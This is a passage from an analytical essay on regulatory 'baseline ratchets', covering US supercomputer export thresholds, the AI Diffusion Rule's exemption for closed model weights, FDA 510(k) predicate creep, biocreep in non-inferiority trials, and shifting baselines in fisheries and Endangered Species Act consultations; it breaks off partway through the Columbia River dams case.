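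GAO's audit of the 2002 increase was harsher. The President's report had named ten companies that would supply 32-processor servers built with Intel's Itanium chip, and predicted that these machines would be widely available early that year. GAO found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. Several of the others said they had no plans to do so, because there was too little software and demand for such powerful servers.

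Unisys was an American company, so its server would not have counted toward decontrol under the foreign availability test. But the Commerce Department had never made that formal assessment. Officials told GAO that industry had "made its case informally", and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

Machines at or below the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing requirements. Defense officials said the government had based the threshold on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on the computers' military uses. A 2001 study by the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration had found that machines with an effective performance of just 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

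The Commerce Department rejected GAO's criticism and said it had consulted other agencies, industry and foreign governments and analyzed the world market. GAO asked for documents showing the market analysis but did not receive them. The State Department conceded several shortcomings in the justification but maintained that governments could no longer control fast computers effectively because buyers could link slower ones together.

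In a defense law for fiscal year 2000, Congress also required annual assessments of the cumulative effect of licensed technology exports on the military capabilities of countries of concern. GAO reported that, as of August 2002, the Defense Department had not completed them. Even complete assessments had to cover only licensed exports, so they would have left out more computers each time the licensing threshold rose. The cumulative effect they reported could have fallen while the power of the computers reaching China increased.

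### Chip progress or earlier decontrol?

Much of the rise was unavoidable. The engineers who designed the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, while most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the government had kept the threshold at its 1992 level, exporters would eventually have needed a license to send an office computer to China. Licensing officials would have struggled to find the few important applications among hundreds of thousands for ordinary computers.

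Buyers could also combine ordinary machines into clusters. A technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. The threshold of 28,000 therefore could not keep that much raw computing power from a country with the right skills. But scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that they did not match the capabilities of a single fast computer. Even if they had, a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS would not explain a threshold of 190,000.

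Foreign competition explains much less. When GAO applied the 1979 Act's definition in 1998, it found that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, though the American threshold for civilian buyers in those countries was already 7,000. Japan and Germany had their own controls, and American companies dominated the market. China's confirmed machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and both countries had built them with American technology. China had also announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine, which American officials could not confirm. By 2002, American exporters could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license, while the threshold for their competitors in the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, was still 28,000.

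Faster chips do not account for most of the final increases either. The machine behind the August 2000 threshold had eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS, or 3,250 per processor. The server behind the 2002 threshold had 32 processors and a rating of about 190,000, or roughly 5,900 per processor. The total rose more than sevenfold, but performance per processor less than doubled. The rest of the increase came from choosing as the new standard a server with four times as many processors. This calculation is rough because MTOPS ratings do not add up exactly across processors. It may also overstate how much the chips improved, since the August 2000 report mentioned another forthcoming machine with four processors and a rating of 24,000, or 6,000 per processor.

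Earlier decontrol probably contributed through sales to friendly countries. From 1996, American companies could sell a computer of any speed to Western Europe or Japan without a license. Foreign officials told GAO they did not enforce American restrictions on reselling these machines. If the Stanford study was right that machines became untraceable after two years, unlicensed sales to the first tier would have weakened the controls on the third tier, and officials could have cited that weakness to justify raising the third tier's threshold. This is a baseline ratchet in which permission to sell to one group of buyers helps justify permission to sell to another.

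Such a ratchet was possible, but nobody has measured it. GAO could not determine whether improper resales from the first tier had occurred, and exporters' records often listed a dealer as the final user. Direct sales to China and India were modest at first. American companies exported 77 fast computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses between January 1996 and September 1997, and 72 percent of all such exports went to the first tier.

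The government also treated later events as proof that its early forecasts had been right. When it announced a 1998 follow-up study by Goodman and two colleagues, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The forecast may have been accurate, but the policy based on it helped make it come true, because in January 1996 the government freed sales of such computers to civilian buyers in China and Russia.

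Ordinary progress in computing would have forced the threshold far above its 1992 level under any workable policy. But that progress is a weaker defense of the jump from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, which outpaced foreign supply, known clusters and the improvement in individual processors. Optimistic industry forecasts explain at least part of the jump, and they would have misled officials even if the baseline had included no earlier exports.

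### Satellite images

The Commerce Department's 2020 licensing rules for private imaging satellites (15 CFR Part 960) treat domestic and foreign availability differently. They sort American satellite systems into three tiers according to the data each can collect. A system belongs in the first tier if substantially the same data are available from sources without an American license, such as foreign companies. It belongs in the second if such data are available only from American licensees, and in the third if nobody offers them yet.

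The first tier has the lightest conditions. In the second, the government can order companies to limit their operations temporarily, for example to stop them from photographing a military operation. Such an order can work because every company that sells the data holds an American license. In the third, the government can add further temporary conditions to the license.

A new American system can therefore loosen the rules for the next one. Once the first company offers a new kind of image, a second company with the same capability belongs in the second tier instead of the third. But only a source outside American licensing can move it into the first tier, where the government would lose the power to order a pause.

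### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which are models whose developers keep the weights private. The rule did not control open weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model.

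The exemption followed the same reasoning as the provision on less sophisticated items in Part 768. Stopping a company from sending a model's weights abroad achieves little if anyone abroad can download a better model. But the exemption also meant that a single release could remove the license requirement for many models at once. Suppose the strongest open model is at level 50, and four closed models at levels 60, 70, 80 and 90 all need licenses. If a developer publishes the weights of a model at level 85, the closed models at 60, 70 and 80 no longer need licenses, even though their owners haven't applied for anything and no official has examined the risk of exporting them.

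The AI Diffusion Rule also did not require the open model to come from abroad. Under the foreign availability test, an American product could not help to decontrol another American product, but under the new rule an American company could free its competitors' models, or its own weaker ones, from controls by publishing a stronger one. This makes some sense, because weights on the internet are available everywhere, whatever their country of origin. But it removed the main feature that had kept American decisions out of the baseline. Negotiations also could not restore the old baseline, as they might for a foreign machine tool, because nobody can recall the copies of a published model.

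The exemption would not have produced a ratchet by itself. Exempting a closed model did not make its weights public, so the level of the best open model would rise only when a developer published a stronger one. But if developers justified such releases by marginal risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, there would be a ratchet among open models, and each new best open model would also exempt more closed models from control.

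For chips, the same rule took nearly the opposite approach. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), many countries would receive an allocation of total processing performance, and exports from January 1, 2025 would count against it. The cap was cumulative, so even a small shipment used up part of the allocation. However, chips for data center companies with a "universal" authorization did not count against a country's allocation, and companies with a "national" authorization had separate allocations. The bureau had also left allocations for future years undecided.

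Neither approach was tested in practice. Companies had until mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule, and days before that deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Exporters therefore never had to seek a license under the control on model weights.

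## Medical devices and drugs: when the last approved product is the comparison

A medical device maker in the United States can bring a new device to market by showing that it is equivalent to one a competitor already sells, and the next manufacturer can then cite the new device. The foreign availability test, by contrast, did not let an exporter cite an American competitor's sales to free its own product from control. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both devices and drugs, calls the older device a predicate and the procedure 510(k) clearance, after a section of the statute. Some drug trials similarly test whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and the new drug can then become the standard for the next trial.

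Far more devices take the 510(k) route than go through a full review. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports 2,895 510(k) clearances and 44 full approvals in fiscal year 2013. Many simple products need neither. *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) cites an estimate that 67% of the devices that manufacturers listed between 2003 and 2007 were exempt from review.

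### How a device gets a 510(k) clearance

Before 1976, American device regulation dealt with misleading labels and unsanitary manufacturing, and companies did not have to prove that their products were safe or worked. The Medical Device Amendments of May 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk, with toothbrushes in class I, infusion pumps in class II, and metal-on-metal hip implants in class III, the riskiest. The law put every new device in class III unless an exception applied. Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the FDA evaluates whether the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

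The main exception covered devices "substantially equivalent" to a type already on the market. According to Shapiro, a Washington lawyer who defends the procedure, Congress expected the exception to be minor and temporary. Its purpose was to keep companies with products already on sale from gaining an advantage over newcomers. But the FDA needed 14 years just to classify the existing devices, and the exception grew into the main route to market.

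The procedure now has five steps:

1. The manufacturer chooses one or more predicates. It can cite devices sold before May 28, 1976 and almost any device cleared since, except those that the FDA removed from the market or a court found adulterated or misbranded.
2. It notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling.
3. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
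4. The FDA compares the technology. If it differs significantly, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence usually comes from laboratory or animal tests, not from trials in patients.
5. If the FDA finds the two devices equivalent, the new one can go on sale, and other manufacturers can cite it as a predicate.

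The fifth step had a weak basis in the 1976 law, which used the devices of that year as a fixed baseline. The FDA nevertheless let manufacturers cite recently cleared devices, a practice known as piggybacking. According to the Institute of Medicine, by 1989 the agency feared that a court would reject the practice and force many devices into premarket approval. In 1990 Congress deliberately replaced the fixed baseline with a moving one by writing piggybacking into the statute, so manufacturers no longer had to show a chain of equivalence back to 1976.

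A new device must be at least as safe as its predicate, so the rule formally tolerates no loss of safety. But laboratory tests can miss a small loss, or a fault that appears only after years in the body.

Manufacturers also do not have to cite the best predicate. Suppose three cleared devices for the same purpose injure 1%, 3% and 5% of patients. A new device that injures 5% is equivalent to the third, so it can pass even though patients would do better with the first. Old predicates also rarely become ineligible. The Institute of Medicine cites an FDA estimate that 29% of cleared devices never went on sale or are no longer available, and manufacturers can still cite them.

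A device can also change after clearance. The manufacturer largely decides when its modifications are together significant enough to require a new submission, so the version on sale may differ considerably from the one the FDA compared with a predicate.

### Predicate creep

Predicate creep is the change that builds up when the FDA clears a series of devices, each slightly different from its predicate. After several rounds, the newest device may have little in common with the first. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes an example that took only two comparisons. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. Ten years later, that system was the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. In 2008 the software was the predicate for a test that identifies where in the body a cancer began. All three used a computer program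 to compare a patient's sample with a database.

Success in detecting drugs is no reason to think that a test can identify a tumor, so the cancer test needed its own evidence. This chain is not evidence that the cancer test works badly, however.

The best-known case is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip system made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA records to trace the system's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 different hip sockets and 15 femoral heads and sleeves.

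There is good evidence of harm in this case. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced or repaired about 13% of these implants within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. A recall does not remove devices already implanted, and Redberg warned in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that patients might need a second, third or fourth operation.

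It is less clear that the long chain of predicates caused the failure. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg's *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023), the ASR XL combined three characteristics that its makers had justified by comparison with different predicates. Characteristics that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together, and a maker can combine them in a single step.

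The device also belonged to class III, for which Congress had always wanted premarket approval. The FDA let some class III devices keep using the 510(k) route until it finished reviewing their classification, and 19 types could still use it in December 2012. Shapiro argues that this transitional problem is irrelevant to how well the procedure works for lower-risk devices. The numbers support him on scale, since class III made up less than 2% of the devices cleared between 1996 and 2009. The hip is therefore strong evidence against clearing high-risk implants without clinical data, but weaker evidence about long chains of moderate-risk devices.

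**Surgical mesh.** Surgeons use mesh to support weak tissue, for example in hernias. Some later inserted it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder slip out of place. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) traced the FDA clearances of 61 such devices and found that all ultimately relied on two products: Ethicon's Mersilene Mesh, in use for hernias since 1954, and Boston Scientific's ProteGen Sling, cleared in 1996.

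Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 products. For those they could match to a randomized trial, the first results appeared a median of 5 years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. A review of the trials by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, concluded that permanent mesh may make prolapse less likely to return but leads to more repeat operations and bladder damage.

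In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study meshes they were already selling. In response to 79 of the 119 orders, the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in another 26 cases it changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. The orders removed many products from the market but produced little evidence about the meshes already implanted in patients. In January 2016 the FDA moved mesh for prolapse into class III.

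In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as public records allowed. They found 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes sold before 1976. A typical new mesh had 33 ancestors across seven generations. None of the 11 ancestors with more than 100 descendants had clinical data in the public record.

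A fixed baseline would not have solved this problem, because the FDA also needed a baseline backed by evidence. If every manufacturer had compared its product directly with Mersilene Mesh, the FDA could have seen more easily how much designs had changed. But no law had required Mersilene's maker to prove the mesh safe and effective before selling it, and its record in hernia repair would not have established its safety in the vagina.

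Zargar and Carr traced the ancestry of the meshes but did not measure injuries. Their most worrying result is that 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. They did not establish whether the 12 had inherited the flaws.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg studied the da Vinci Si, a robotic system for keyhole surgery that the FDA cleared in February 2009. Comparing dozens of ancestors in technical detail takes a long time, so they used the FDA's product codes, which group devices by use and technology. A new code in the chain suggests that something important may have changed. They found 50 devices in the network, including the da Vinci Si, under 15 product codes. The ancestors included laparoscopes, instruments for freezing tissue and a surgical sponge.

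The network contained large jumps as well as small steps. Several branches, each with one or two main functions, led to a single machine that combined them all. Most of the large jumps relied on several predicates, including what Lefkovich and Rothenberg call "step" devices, which are designed to move a technology toward a particular use. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that a company could seek clearance for a step device solely to cite it later. Any marginal test with a moving baseline creates an incentive to do this.

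Lefkovich and Rothenberg acknowledge that their study measures only how far the technology moved. They did not test whether the changes made surgery more dangerous, and they point out that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, though their data include 24 moderate-risk recalls for the Si model. They also did not check whether some product codes had changed for administrative reasons, which would make the technology seem to have moved further than it had.

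### What recalls show

Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 looked for a statistical link between predicates and later safety problems. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, identified 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for faults highly likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 had used a predicate with its own class I recall.

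They then compared devices descended from recalled predicates with a matched group. The descendants were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The interval is wide, but even 3.6 times is a large difference.

The result fits better with new devices inheriting faults from predicates they closely resemble than with a series of small changes making devices more dangerous. A rule that limited each new device to smaller changes would not fix an inherited fault, and might preserve it for longer.

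A ban on recalled predicates would catch only some of these cases. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. After learning of a fault in one of the others, the FDA would have to find and examine every device descended from it. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine found that the agency's data systems were not good enough to trace these chains.

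The other *JAMA* study covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, about 11% of which had a class I or class II recall. According to MedTech Dive, devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because hidden faults tend to be discovered within a few years. The researchers were cautious about changing the law and wrote that regulators would have to weigh several factors.

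Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, that many recalls are corrections to products that stay on the market. He added that even a class I recall may result from a change made after clearance, in which case it would be unrelated to the FDA's comparison.

Recall rates also do not show that the 510(k) route is less safe than full review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that from 2008 to 2017, devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as likely to have a class I recall. Premarket approval covers the riskiest products, such as those that keep patients alive, so the difference probably reflects the devices more than the review. A fair test would compare similar devices reviewed under each procedure.

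### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and the defense

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to review the 510(k) procedure. The Institute's 2011 report found that a 510(k) decision shows only that a new device is equivalent to an older one, whose safety and effectiveness the FDA may never have assessed. Shapiro summarizes the report as concluding that the procedure cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and that the government should scrap it.

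Shapiro answers that the alternative is impractical. In 2013 the FDA cleared about 65 devices for each one it approved after a full review, and he doubts the agency could ever have applied full review widely. Even full review gives less assurance than its name suggests. Redberg noted that premarket approval does not always require randomized trials.

Supporters of the procedure also argue that a moving baseline allows devices to improve. When Congress amended the law in 1990, a House committee expected the standard of safety and effectiveness to rise slowly with the products on the market, rather than stay tied to those of 1976. The new wording clarified that a device could be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent. Lefkovich and Rothenberg add that if manufacturers could submit only identical devices, there would be no innovation. In their view, small-scale creep benefits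 patients when there is enough evidence that each new device is safe.

This argument would be stronger if manufacturers had to match the best device available, as the GAMAB principle requires in European transport. The 510(k) rule allows improvement but does not require it, so whether patients get the better devices depends on what doctors and hospitals buy. Those buyers may not know which devices are better if nobody has run a trial.

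Neither side has the injury rate for each successive generation of the same kind of device, which would settle the dispute. The ancestry studies counted generations without measuring injuries. The recall studies compared devices according to their predicates but did not test whether risk rises as chains grow longer.

### How the FDA responded

The FDA first turned to devices with several predicates. An internal analysis had found more adverse event reports, on average, for devices whose submissions cited more than five predicates. The agency was especially concerned about split predicates, where a manufacturer cites one device to establish the intended use and another for the technology. It proposed to restrict or eliminate them, and industry groups objected that this could discourage innovation. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that later guidelines reject split predicates.

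Even under this restriction, a manufacturer can combine features from several predicates that share an intended use. A hip implant assembled from features of earlier ones might therefore still qualify for 510(k) clearance, if its device class allowed that route.

In November 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of new devices that relied on old predicates, starting with those more than ten years old, to push manufacturers to compare their devices with more modern products. In 2019 it also asked for comments on whether some old devices should become ineligible as predicates, which might have required new powers from Congress. Commenters replied that an old implant may have decades of evidence behind it. For software, a recent predicate may be better because it has modern protection against hackers. The FDA dropped its focus on age.

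The proposal would probably have done little about predicate creep. Zargar and Carr found that the immediate predicates of new meshes had been on the market for only about four and a half years on average, so most would have passed a ten-year test. The older devices were further back in the chain of predicates. A strict age limit would also have kept manufacturers from returning to an older device with a good record, which is one of the few ways to slow a moving baseline.

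The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guidance issued that September, looks at the quality of the predicate instead. It recommends choosing one that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed as safely and as well as expected;
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its use or design;
- has had no recall related to its design.

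Manufacturers do not have to follow these recommendations. The FDA's *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023), a public briefing on the draft, gives the example of a company with a new device for measuring bone. The only valid predicate has had a design-related recall. The company can still cite it, but should state that it found no better predicate and explain how its tests address the fault. This would help with known inherited faults, but all four recommendations concern the predicate's own record. None involves comparing the new device with a more distant ancestor or choosing a predicate that has its own clinical evidence. The EU's rule on reference models is meant to address the second gap for AI.

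A second draft from the same month describes when a manufacturer may need clinical data, for example when the technology or the patients differ, or when doctors have discovered a new risk in the predicate. Requiring data in these cases would interrupt a chain where the old evidence no longer applies. Lefkovich and Rothenberg similarly propose that the FDA map all predicate relationships and require more evidence, such as a small clinical trial, wherever the map shows a large jump.

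The drafts were still not final more than two years later. In December 2025, RAPS (2025), a regulatory affairs organization, reported that the device company Abbott had asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance on predicates and two related drafts. For fiscal year 2026, the FDA aimed to act on half of its remaining drafts from before October 2020, which excludes drafts from 2023. The agency has been more active on particular technologies. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the agency published the draft in September 2026 and planned a workshop on systems that can operate autonomously or remotely. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI and surgical robots among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

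### Biocreep in drug trials

If an effective treatment exists, giving some patients a placebo may be unethical. A drug company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is cheaper, safer or easier to take.

Biocreep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control in the next generation of trials.

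Suppose drug A improves patients' scores by 10 points more than a placebo does, and regulators accept any new drug that is no more than 3 points worse than its comparator. Drug B is 2.5 points worse than A, drug C is 2.5 points worse than B, and each later drug is 2.5 points worse than the one before it. After n generations, the remaining benefit is 10 − 2.5n points. Drug E, four generations after A, is no better than a placebo, although every trial correctly showed a loss within the margin.

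A fixed baseline prevents this. If regulators require every new drug to preserve at least half of A's original benefit, each one must beat a placebo by at least 5 points. Drug B passes, C barely passes, and D fails. The rule is much weaker if each drug must preserve only half of its own comparator's benefit, because the minimum halves with each generation.

| Drug | Benefit over placebo in the example | Minimum if it must keep half of drug A's benefit | Lowest possible minimum if each drug must keep half of its comparator's benefit |
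|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | (original drug) | (original drug) |
| B | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 0.625 |

Regulators use a rule of this kind. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that American and European guidelines typically aim to preserve at least 50% of the comparator's effect. They also call for a margin based on how much loss would be clinically acceptable, and the trial should use the narrower of the two. But the comparator may itself have entered the market through a non-inferiority trial. The rule stops a series of such approvals from eroding the effect only if someone traces the effect back to a comparison with a placebo.

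*A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing the non-inferiority margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug. The article points out that if drug B was itself tested against drug A, a trial that compares drug C with B does not check how much of A's benefit over a placebo remains. This matters for migraine because several approved drugs of one class have similar but not identical effects.

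### How likely biocreep is

The worked example assumes that every new drug is worse than the last and that every one passes, which is unlikely in real trials. Researchers normally design a non-inferiority trial so that a drug whose true loss equals the whole margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. If four drugs in a row were each worse than the last by the full margin, the chance that all four would pass is about one in 2.6 million. Drugs with smaller losses are more likely to pass, but they erode the benefit more slowly. Many new drugs are as good as their comparators or better, and the better ones can reverse an earlier loss.

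Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested this with simulations in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010). They varied the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and the statistical method, and found that biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed between trials.

A decline in a drug's benefit is dangerous because regulators may be relying on old data. Suppose drug A once had a benefit of 10 points, but bacteria have become resistant and its benefit has fallen to 6. A new drug that is 2.5 points worse than drug A now has a benefit of only 3.5, but a regulator who relies on the old trials would estimate 7.5. Requiring new drugs to preserve half of the original benefit would not solve this unless someone measured drug A's benefit again, because a fixed baseline protects patients only while the old measurement is still accurate.

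Patients who do not follow their assigned treatment also make biocreep more likely. If some people in each group take the other group's drug, the two groups' results become more alike, and a worse drug looks equivalent. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If that chance is 10% for each drug, the chance that four such drugs would all pass is still only one in 10,000, but that is about 256 times what it would be at 2.5%.

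Companies may also choose wide margins, because a narrow one requires a larger and more expensive trial. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* examined registered and published trials and concluded that the choice of margin does not, on average, protect against a loss of effect. Companies and regulators may therefore not always apply the rules as strictly as the simple calculation assumes.

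Heart devices have the problems of both systems. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reviewed cardiology trials and found that many compared one manufacturer's stent or heart valve with another's, even though the new device had no clear advantage to justify a loss of effectiveness. Some trials used a margin above 1.5, so a new device could pass even if the trial had not ruled out a 50% higher complication rate. If the rate rose by 50% in each of three generations, it would reach about 3.4 times the original. The review describes this kind of creep as a risk but does not report that it has happened.

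The remedy for biocreep depends on a reliable measurement of the original product's benefit. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that comparing a new treatment with a standard one makes sense only if there is good evidence for the standard. For migraine drugs, regulators can go back to placebo-controlled trials. The surgical meshes of 1976 have no comparable evidence, so regulators could not calculate the minimum benefit under a rule that later meshes must preserve half of the original benefit.

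## Fisheries, endangered species and air quality: when present conditions are the starting point

Like the regulators of surgical mesh, fisheries scientists often lack a reliable measurement of the original state, because people had fished most stocks for generations before anyone counted them. In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that, as a result, each generation of scientists takes the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later changes against them. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the lower level becomes their baseline.

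Suppose a fish stock falls by 30% during each of three successive scientists' careers. Each scientist sees a 30% loss, but the stock falls by 66% in total.

Pauly wanted scientists to make more use of old accounts that they tended to dismiss as anecdotes. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy them. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had largely disappeared from those waters.

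### Do people really forget?

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested Pauly's argument in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* by surveying 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. Fish populations in the region had declined steeply over the previous 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

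Some of this difference would appear even if everyone's memory were perfect. A longer career gives a fisher more chances of an exceptional catch and more time to watch a site decline. The better evidence for Pauly's view is that few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also supports it, because it compared fishers' views of the same period. Older fishers tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones.

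Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, say that a proper test for the syndrome requires that the environment has really changed and that the changes people report are consistent with the biological data. They also distinguish generational amnesia, in which young people do not know what conditions were like before their time, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves and believe that things have always been as they are now. They found signs of both when they asked people in an English village about local birds.

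Older people can tell younger ones what they have missed, but only if they remember it themselves. In Imperial College London's press release about the study, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), one of the researchers warned that time can distort memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

Later studies of British birds disagree about how much shifting baseline syndrome matters. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten species and found evidence of the syndrome among the public. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants were more likely to know how far the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined, and more likely to support protecting them. A few participants showed personal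 amnesia.

*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* found that experience had no significant effect on conservation managers' views of current, maximum or target bird numbers. Its analysis suggested that any effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice.

Pauly's claim was about professionals, so the study of managers is more relevant to it. But the findings may not apply to fisheries. Volunteers have counted British birds for decades, so a manager can look up the figures instead of relying on memory. Few fish stocks have comparable records from before heavy fishing began.

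### Baselines that move by rule

A baseline can also move when a law requires officials to start from present conditions, even if nobody has forgotten the past. In the 1980s, for example, a regional planning council estimated that 10 to 16 million salmon and steelhead had once returned to the Columbia River each year. Officials who assess the river's federal dams know that far fewer return today, but they still start from the river's present state, and better historical records would not change that.

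The rule comes from the US Endangered Species Act. Federal agencies must ensure that the projects they carry out, fund or authorize are not likely to jeopardize a threatened or endangered species. If a project may harm such a species, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for marine species and migratory fish such as salmon, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The consulted agency then writes a biological opinion, in which it considers the current status of the species, the effects of the project, the likely effects of future state and private activities, and the "environmental baseline".

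The environmental baseline is the condition of the species or its critical habitat in the affected area, without the consequences of the proposed project. It includes:

- the past and present impacts of all human activities in the area;
- the expected impacts of other proposed federal projects in the area that have already been through formal or early consultation;
- the impacts of state and private actions that take place at the same time as the consultation;
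- the impacts of federal activities and facilities that the agency has no discretion to change.

The two agencies last revised the definition in April 2024, in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Regulations for Interagency Cooperation*. It was still in force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026).

Under the second item on the list, a project can enter the baseline before anyone starts building it, so each approval changes the starting point for the next decision. Whether this creates a baseline ratchet depends on how the agency uses the baseline.

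Suppose a river has 1,000 salmon, the population is likely to die out if it falls below 600, and each new project kills 5% of the fish that remain. If an agency compared each project only with the current population and decided that a 5% loss was too small to matter, every project would pass. Ten projects would leave 599 fish, and twenty would leave 358.

The agency could instead add each project's effect to the baseline and check whether the result is below 600. Nine projects would pass, leaving 630 fish, and the agency would refuse the tenth. The baseline moves the same way under both methods, but under this one each approval makes the next harder to justify, because it brings the population closer to the limit.

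### The Columbia River dams

The National Marine Fisheries Service used a version of the first method in 2004, when it assessed a ten-year plan for operating federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. Young salmon and steelhead have to pass these dams on their way to the sea, and many die.

In 2000 the Service had found that operating the dams as proposed would jeopardize eight species, though it thought that other measures, such as habitat restoration, could prevent this. A court rejected that opinion because the other measures were too uncertain. The Service then wrote a new opinion, which found that the dams would not jeopardize any of the 13 protected species in the area. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), noted that the new opinion did not point to any improvement in the condition of the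 fish. The Service had reached a different result by changing the comparison, in four steps:

1. It imagined a "reference operation", the way of running the existing dams that it considered best for the fish.
2. It decided that some operations for irrigation, flood control and power generation were outside the agencies' discretion, and left their effects out of the project under review.
3. It compared the proposed operation with the reference operation.
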